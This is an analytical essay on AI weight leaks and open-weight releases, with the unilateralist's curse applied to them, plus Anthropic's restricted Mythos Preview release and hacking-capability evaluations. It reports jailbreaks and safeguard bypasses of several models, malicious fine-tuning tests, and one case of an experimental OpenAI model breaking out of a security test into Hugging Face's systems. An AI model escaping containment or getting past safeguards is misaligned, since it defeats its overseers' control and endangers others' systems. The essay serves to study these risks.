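Meta used much the same access rules for LLaMA as for OPT-175B. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), it decided case by case whether to approve academics, people in government and other researchers. The licence allowed only research. About a week after the announcement, an unidentified user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the complete weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that people quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta asked for the copies to be removed.

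Cottier had pointed out the same weakness in OPT-175B before LLaMA existed. Anyone with access could pass the weights on or post them publicly, which he called a "unilateral open-sourcing event". He knew of no such leak, perhaps because few people could have used the files. Meta needed 16 processors to run OPT-175B, whereas hobbyists could run the smaller LLaMA models.

### How controlled access creates capable actors

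When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it alone can publish them, unless somebody steals them. When it sends them to approved researchers, each recipient becomes a capable actor. Suppose that N people hold the weights and each has a probability q of posting them. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a leak is

1 − (1 − q)^N

This is the formula for the curse, with q in place of 1 − F(−V*), the chance that one actor wrongly favours a harmful step. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people might qualify for access to OPT-175B, with a plausible range of 200 to 3,000. The table uses his figures and two smaller groups for comparison. It assumes that every recipient means well and posts the weights only if they overestimate the benefits.

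| People with the weights | Harmful leak (V* = −2) | Worse leak (V* = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 49.9% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 99.0% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 74.1% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 98.3% |

In the last column, the harm is so plain that only about one person in 740 would misjudge it. That makes a leak unlikely with four recipients, but not with a thousand. To keep the risk below 5% with a thousand recipients, Meta would have needed each of them to have less than a one in 19,000 chance of posting the files.

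The real risk could be lower, because approved researchers share professional norms and have reputations to lose, or higher, because a recipient might leak the files out of spite or fail to secure them. Nobody has established why the 4chan user posted LLaMA, or whether that person was an approved researcher, so the leak may not have been the well-meaning mistake that the curse describes. A single leak is enough to release the model whatever the motive, so the calculation stays the same.

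Developers can let outsiders study a model without giving so many people the ability to leak it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, recommend access arrangements for researchers and auditors that keep the weights under the developer's control. This limits some kinds of research, but adding another researcher creates much less risk of a leak.

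### What followed the leak

Researchers soon adapted LLaMA into chatbots. *Large Language Models* (2024) describes three of them, Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco. The best version of Guanaco took 24 hours to train on one processor and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on one chatbot test, though a single test like this is weak evidence of how well it handles harder tasks. According to *Transformer models* (2023), volunteers released another version in April 2023, trained on conversations they had written themselves.

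These projects show that access to LLaMA was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the leak was useful, because university researchers could have applied to Meta for the weights and built many of the same things. The leak mattered more to hobbyists and others whom Meta would probably have turned down.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its practices now that the model was freely available.

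There is little evidence that the leak caused serious harm. No publicly known major attack depended on the leaked weights, but Meta could not monitor the leaked copies, so smaller abuses could easily have gone unnoticed. Seger and colleagues wrote later that year that AI models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, and that openness in AI had so far done more good than harm. They expected this to change as models improved.

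Meta had chosen to restrict access, and one person overrode that choice for everyone. It is much less clear that the result was worse than if the weights had stayed with approved researchers. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta and Microsoft released Llama 2, with weights that businesses as well as researchers could download. Meta had commercial reasons for this release, so it does not prove that the leak was harmless. But it gave people a legal and generally better substitute, and the leaked files then added little to what they could already do.

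## Open-weight models near the frontier

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed almost as well as the best one OpenAI then sold. Since then, developers in China and the United States have released more open-weight models that trail the strongest closed ones by months. Each open release therefore gives everyone unsupervised access to roughly the capabilities that customers of closed models had under supervision a few months earlier.

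The table lists four of these releases. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, alter and sell a model.

| Model | Weights published | Licence | Parameters | Hardware for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | MIT | 671 billion | A server with eight or more top-end processors |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 117 billion | One 80-gigabyte processor |
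| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 2026 | MIT | About 750 billion | A server similar to R1's |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | Custom | 2.8 trillion | Several such servers |

### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach four months earlier with its o1 model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest could run on a laptop.

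In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the Chinese outlet 36Kr two reasons for the company's openness, neither of which depends on how likely misuse is. He said that secrecy protects a lead only briefly when a technology is changing fast, and that publishing attracts talented people.

DeepSeek's original paper on R1 included no tests of whether the model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer. Soon after the release, researchers at Cisco put 50 harmful requests to R1 using an automated method for getting around safeguards, and it refused none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with about a quarter. The practical danger was probably modest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, so it was probably of little use to criminals either.

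R1 also changed what other developers did. Before the end of January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In March he announced that it would release one.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. It planned to release gpt-oss in early summer 2025, then moved it to later in the summer, and on 11 July postponed it again, days before the new launch date. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests, because nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the model 25 days later in two sizes, the smaller of which could run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The company said it wanted to reach people who couldn't afford closed models or had to keep data on their own machines, and to have developers abroad build on American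 technology.

Testing an open-weight model as released reveals little about its risks, because users can retrain it. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for some purpose.

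They trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find hidden text. They compared the altered model with o3, OpenAI's best closed model at the time, and with other developers' open-weight models.

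The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have raised biological capability slightly compared with other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) highlights one of the closer results, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

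The comparison with o3 was meant to show whether gpt-oss was dangerous by OpenAI's own standard. The comparison with other open models measured its marginal risk, so the baseline depended on other companies' release decisions. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had been wrong to publish, their mistakes would have made OpenAI's release look safer. The last step of the GPT-2 release raised the same problem, but OpenAI had taken every earlier step itself and could review them all. With several companies releasing open models, each could truthfully say that it had added little risk. DeepSeek made a similar marginal-risk comparison part of its own release policy in December 2026.

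OpenAI's test was stricter than it had to be. It compared a version of gpt-oss retrained for harm with rivals that nobody had retrained, which overstates how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 also did not depend on what other companies had done. But the tests covered only two fields and used the training methods and software of 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better ones.

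### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it ranked first among open models and third among all models on a widely used index. Z.ai released the weights for free but sold hosted access and subscriptions costing $12.60 to $112 a month, so the free model probably also served as advertising. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, though still well behind the strongest American models. Z.ai had reported no hacking tests of its own.

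Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. Demand overwhelmed the company's computers within days of the launch, and it stopped accepting new subscribers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), suggests that a company in that position might give its model away so that other companies with more chips can run it. This spreads the model further than Moonshot could by itself, and Moonshot can still sell its own service. Moonshot did not answer Krywko's request for comment, so this explanation is Chan's interpretation.

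The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI used the eleven days to test K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

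The institutes also tested the models' ability to attack a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. A real attack would be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms.

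The assessment came out on 23 July, four days before the weights, so the hosted period worked like a very short staged release. The outside testing was good, but no outside body had any power over the schedule, and neither government's institute could make a Beijing company wait.

Both Chinese developers have since taken more care. In August Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing K3's successor, K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cut doesn't seem to have achieved much. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi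 K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so removing hacking material from that last stage would not have removed the hacking skills K3 already had. Hacking skill also overlaps heavily with programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually estimate the lag by matching an open model to the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index of model ability, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a similar index for hacking. *How far behind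 are open models?* compared results on 17 separate benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
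| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The lower end of AISI's July range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI put less weight on the network result because it had fewer networks than tasks. It may have slightly overstated the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The figures apply only to hacking.

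In July, AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in capability that two closed models had made in April. By December, one open model, K3.1 Pro, had done so. It reached the level of Anthropic's June model in October, and its weights were released in November. AISI therefore concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while both became more capable.

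The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason for some caution about the smallest figures, since developers can train models for public tests, deliberately or by accident. Eight to ten months may therefore be a better estimate of how far open models trail the frontier on unfamiliar work.

On the other hand, the lag can overstate how much protection people have. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but most criminals can't do that. If closed models refuse to help someone, an open model six months behind the frontier may be the best hacking tool available to them. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

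Hardware slows the spread of these models less than their size suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But users can rent them from hosting companies, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

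### Meta stops publishing its best models

Meta had done more than any other large American company to make open weights normal. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open models were the way forward, and in April 2025 the company released Llama 4. Three months later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it did not release the weights. Zuckerberg had mentioned safety, but Meta was also spending heavily on AI and had good commercial reasons to stop releasing the weights of its best models.

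The change made little difference to what people could download. OpenAI released gpt-oss six days after Zuckerberg's warning, and by then DeepSeek and Moonshot had stronger open models than Meta. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, which found that seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

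The curse predicts this when a developer other than the most permissive one becomes more cautious. Meta's retreat mattered more to organisations that avoid Chinese models. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that users often can't find out what went into an open-weight model. But those organisations could still turn to OpenAI, Google or the American start-up Thinking Machines, which released its first open model in July 2026.

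### What Washington and Beijing allow

The US government has mostly encouraged open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more American open models, partly to keep the rest of the world from depending on Chinese ones. A newer White House framework invites voluntary reviews of some closed models for hacking risk but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

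The US government has more power over models hosted in the United States than over weights published abroad. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within two weeks, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no US order could withdraw.

American controls on chip exports, which began in 2022, have left Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Chan argues that this shortage makes open release more attractive, because other companies can then run the models for users. The controls may therefore reduce the number of developers able to build a frontier model while making the rest more willing to publish.

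Closed models may also help competitors catch up. The Decoder reports that a US government science adviser accused Moonshot of training a model on the answers of an Anthropic model, a technique called distillation. If the accusation is true, competitors can copy some of a model's capability through hosted access, even though the weights stay secret.

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which many people took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and control, and thinks the government hasn't settled how to balance these with openness.

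He doubts that fear of dissidents will force a decision, since the state already watches domestic internet use closely, but thinks hacking against Chinese interests might. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly told the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing may decide models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release openly (Shen, 2026).

Several of the most permissive developers therefore answer to one government, which changes the probabilities in the unilateralist's curse. In the basic model with five laboratories, adding a government that makes its own independent judgment and can stop them all cuts the chance of a harmful release (V* = −1) from 57.8% to about 9%, but the government would also block a beneficial release (V* = +1) about 16% of the time. This calculation assumes that the government judges what is good for the world, whereas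 Beijing is more likely to consider what is good for China. China gains influence and business when its models are used around the world, while other countries would bear much of any damage.

If Beijing forbade open release, the next most permissive developer would determine how capable open models are. That would probably be an American or European company with an older or weaker model, so open models would fall further behind the frontier but would not disappear.

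### The argument over open weights

The main argument against publishing weights is that the developer permanently loses control of the model, including the ability to fix a weak safeguard. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells hosted access and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

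Attackers may also move faster than the people they attack. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases. The model identified the flaws and built attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software companies could ship updates sooner, but many organisations are slow to install them. One critic quoted by The Next Web says a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a criminal gang can.

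Supporters of open weights can point to benefits that hosted access doesn't provide. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. The model can't change or disappear if its developer loses interest, and users can adapt it to a narrow task. Some safety research also requires the weights, including some of AISI's own. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence.

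The best example of defensive use comes from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Staff there first tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models, but safeguards blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2. A closed developer could have solved this by approving Hugging Face for special access in advance, but a small organisation may not know that it needs such access until somebody attacks it. Commey raises the related possibility that restrictions can delay ordinary defenders more than well-funded attackers.

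Supporters also argue that competition from open models holds down prices and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees, and he also told Hall that restricting American developers would do little when people could get similar models elsewhere. This second argument is stronger than the Brown students' 2019 claim that others could copy GPT-2, because other developers now publish such models, but it still doesn't justify being the first to release one.

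### What harm has anyone documented?

So far, the public evidence shows interest and ability more clearly than damage. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's limits. The Firefox attacks took place in a controlled test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions one real case, in which researchers at the security company Dream found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. However, an open-source agent does not necessarily run on an open-weight model, and the attackers might have succeeded with other tools.

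The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, because the companies that host models are best placed to notice misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic found out because the attackers were using its servers, and it closed their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own machines, investigators might have seen the break-ins without learning which model the attackers had used. Counts of known incidents will therefore understate the misuse of open models relative to closed ones.

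### Who set the limit, and was it a mistake?

Among the developers able to build a model at a given level of ability, the one most willing to release it has largely decided when that level became available for download. At first this was DeepSeek, and by the summer of 2026 it was Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, which delayed open access to similar hacking skills by roughly four to seven months. That gives defenders some time to prepare, but far less than the 23 months it took someone to copy GPT-3 and share the result.

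The cautious developers' choices are poor evidence that these releases were harmful. OpenAI and Google publish weaker open models, so they don't object to open weights in general, and they make money by keeping their best models closed. The permissive developers' choices also reflected their own business needs, not just a more optimistic view of the common good. Moonshot was short of computers, and Z.ai had subscriptions to sell.

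Nobody has shown that any of the four releases was a mistake. Newer models have overtaken R1 and gpt-oss, which now add almost nothing to what an attacker can do, and neither is known to have caused a disaster. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are more capable and have been public for less than six months, so it is too early to judge them by results. Showing that publishing them did more harm than good would require estimating both the attacks they made possible and the attacks they helped stop, such as the one on Hugging Face. The Firefox result makes GLM-5.3 look like the most doubtful release so far, but it too measures only one side of that comparison.

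Judging releases one at a time may also miss the problem. In less than two years, a series of small steps led from a model with little practical use to one that can break into a simulated company network without help. If that was a mistake, it lies in the series as a whole, which no single developer chose.

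## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public, because the model was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Within a month OpenAI had a public model that was nearly as capable, and nine weeks after the announcement Anthropic was selling a model of the same class, with safeguards, to everyone.

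### The evidence for holding it back

To attack a program, a hacker must find a flaw in it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser, usually without human help after the first instruction. One flaw it found, which was 27 years old, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

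The improvement was most striking in writing exploits. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

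The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. Every leading laboratory was pursuing the same improvements, so the number of actors with this ability was likely to grow whether or not anyone else wanted a hacking model.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would let it prove later what it knew in April. The hashes don't let anyone judge how serious a flaw is, but Anthropic also had security contractors review 198 reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

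### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Apple; Cisco; the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners had only hosted access to the model, so they could not leak its weights the way somebody had leaked LLaMA's.

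Carlini and colleagues expected such models to favour defenders eventually, because developers can use them to check code before they ship it. They thought attackers might gain more in the short term if laboratories released the models carelessly. The restricted release was meant to let defenders start on the most important systems before similar models became widely available. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 to gain time, but Anthropic could point to real software flaws and had given selected defenders a specific task in the meantime.

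Anthropic also meant the restriction on this class of model to be temporary. It hoped to offer such models to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous requests.

### How quickly rivals caught up

Anthropic estimated at the launch that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had done so in three of ten.

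| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| By early May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The public, with safeguards; vetted defenders, with fewer |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The public, with safeguards (Fable 5); Glasswing partners, with fewer (Mythos 5) |
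| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Governments and trusted partners |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Anyone, as downloadable weights |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Anyone, as downloadable weights |

These models differed in capability. AISI had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the partners received a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten attempts and did not complete the second.

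Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the figure could be from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic therefore did have a lead, but a smaller one than it had estimated.

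Open-weight developers took longer. Kimi K3 completed the first simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, but by then UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models complete it. No one could download a model of roughly this class until Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced the first one.

Limited releases did not stop attackers from using AI. In May, Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. Google did not name the model but did not believe it was Mythos or its own Gemini.

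### Was it marketing?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, he pointed out that the public could already use GPT-5.5.

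The public evidence gives him some support on finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it, but only one was a real security flaw, and its severity was low. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI notes that recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but this could be because companies suddenly spent money on looking for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

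Writing exploits is a different skill from finding flaws, and Mythos showed a clear jump in that ability. Since exploits were Anthropic's main stated worry, the evidence supports its reason for caution better than it supports the popular idea that only Mythos could find these flaws.

Publicity and sincere concern can also go together. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but that he expected the caution to be justified. He cited maintainers who had noticed a sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said the reports had changed from obvious rubbish to real findings about a month earlier. These accounts support the general alarm about AI and hacking, but they do not show that Mythos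 caused the improvement.

### Anthropic's own wider release

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have disagreed more about the safeguards than about the danger. On 14 April OpenAI wrote that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. On 2 June it repeated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed them.

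One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the work may have been nearly finished when it wrote the earlier post. GPT-5.5 had also been on sale for weeks, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry. Public information doesn't show how much each of these affected the timing.

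Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier detects one of these, a weaker model replies instead. Anthropic chose settings that also block many harmless requests, but said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

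On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It did so after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary programming work more often.

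By Anthropic's account, this looks like a spoiler case, in which one actor blocks something useful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim more easily. The government also had to decide before anyone had run those comparisons.

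### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic reported in its May update on Project Glasswing that about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in just over a month. Some partners fixed them quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times its usual number of fixes in one release. By October the partners and Anthropic had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

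Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and kept a public count of the flaws it reported. The security site Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
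| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day, so the number of flaws awaiting a fix roughly tripled. At that rate of fixes, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

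Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the project most closely, gives less favorable figures. He found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares this with 37,966 findings and 1,654 duplicates, and notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

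The comparison of 217 with 37,966 exaggerates the failure, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone who could fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's criticism, accepts part of the criticism but adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own products, the fix never appears in the ledger. That is a fair defence, but it also means the public must rely on the companies' own accounts of most of the project's benefits, which is what Schneier objected to.

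Garrity's best evidence concerns quality. In September, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's contractors had mostly agreed with Claude in April, but maintainers know better how people use their software. Even so, the maintainers themselves considered about half of the flaws serious.

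He also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers, so a long queue of unreported flaws is dangerous in itself.

Publishing a fix carries risks too, as the GLM-5.3 tests on Firefox showed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours, which had previously taken weeks. One Windows exploit took 31 minutes. A fix therefore protects only users who install it promptly.

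Much of the repair work did not need the restricted model. In May Anthropic released a tool that let business customers scan their own code with Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, and in three weeks they used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They worked faster than open-source maintainers mainly because they were repairing their own software. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have come from persuading companies to look for flaws, which Anthropic could have done without restricting Mythos Preview.

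### Who gets to defend themselves?

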